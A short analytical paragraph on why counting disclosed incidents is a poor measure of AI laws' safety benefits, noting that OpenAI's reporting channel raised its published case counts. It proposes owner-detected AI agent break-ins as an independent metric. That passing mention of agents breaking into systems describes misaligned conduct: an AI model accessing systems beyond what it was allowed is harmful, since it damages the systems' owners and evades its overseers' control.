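Measuring the safety benefits of AI laws will be difficult because disclosure changes the number of incidents that people know about. OpenAI published most of its cases after it set up a way to report them, so a simple count would make 2026 look more dangerous than 2025 even if its agents had become safer. Researchers could get a better measure from data that doesn't depend on what developers choose to report, such as the number of AI agent break-ins that the owners of the affected systems detected themselves.
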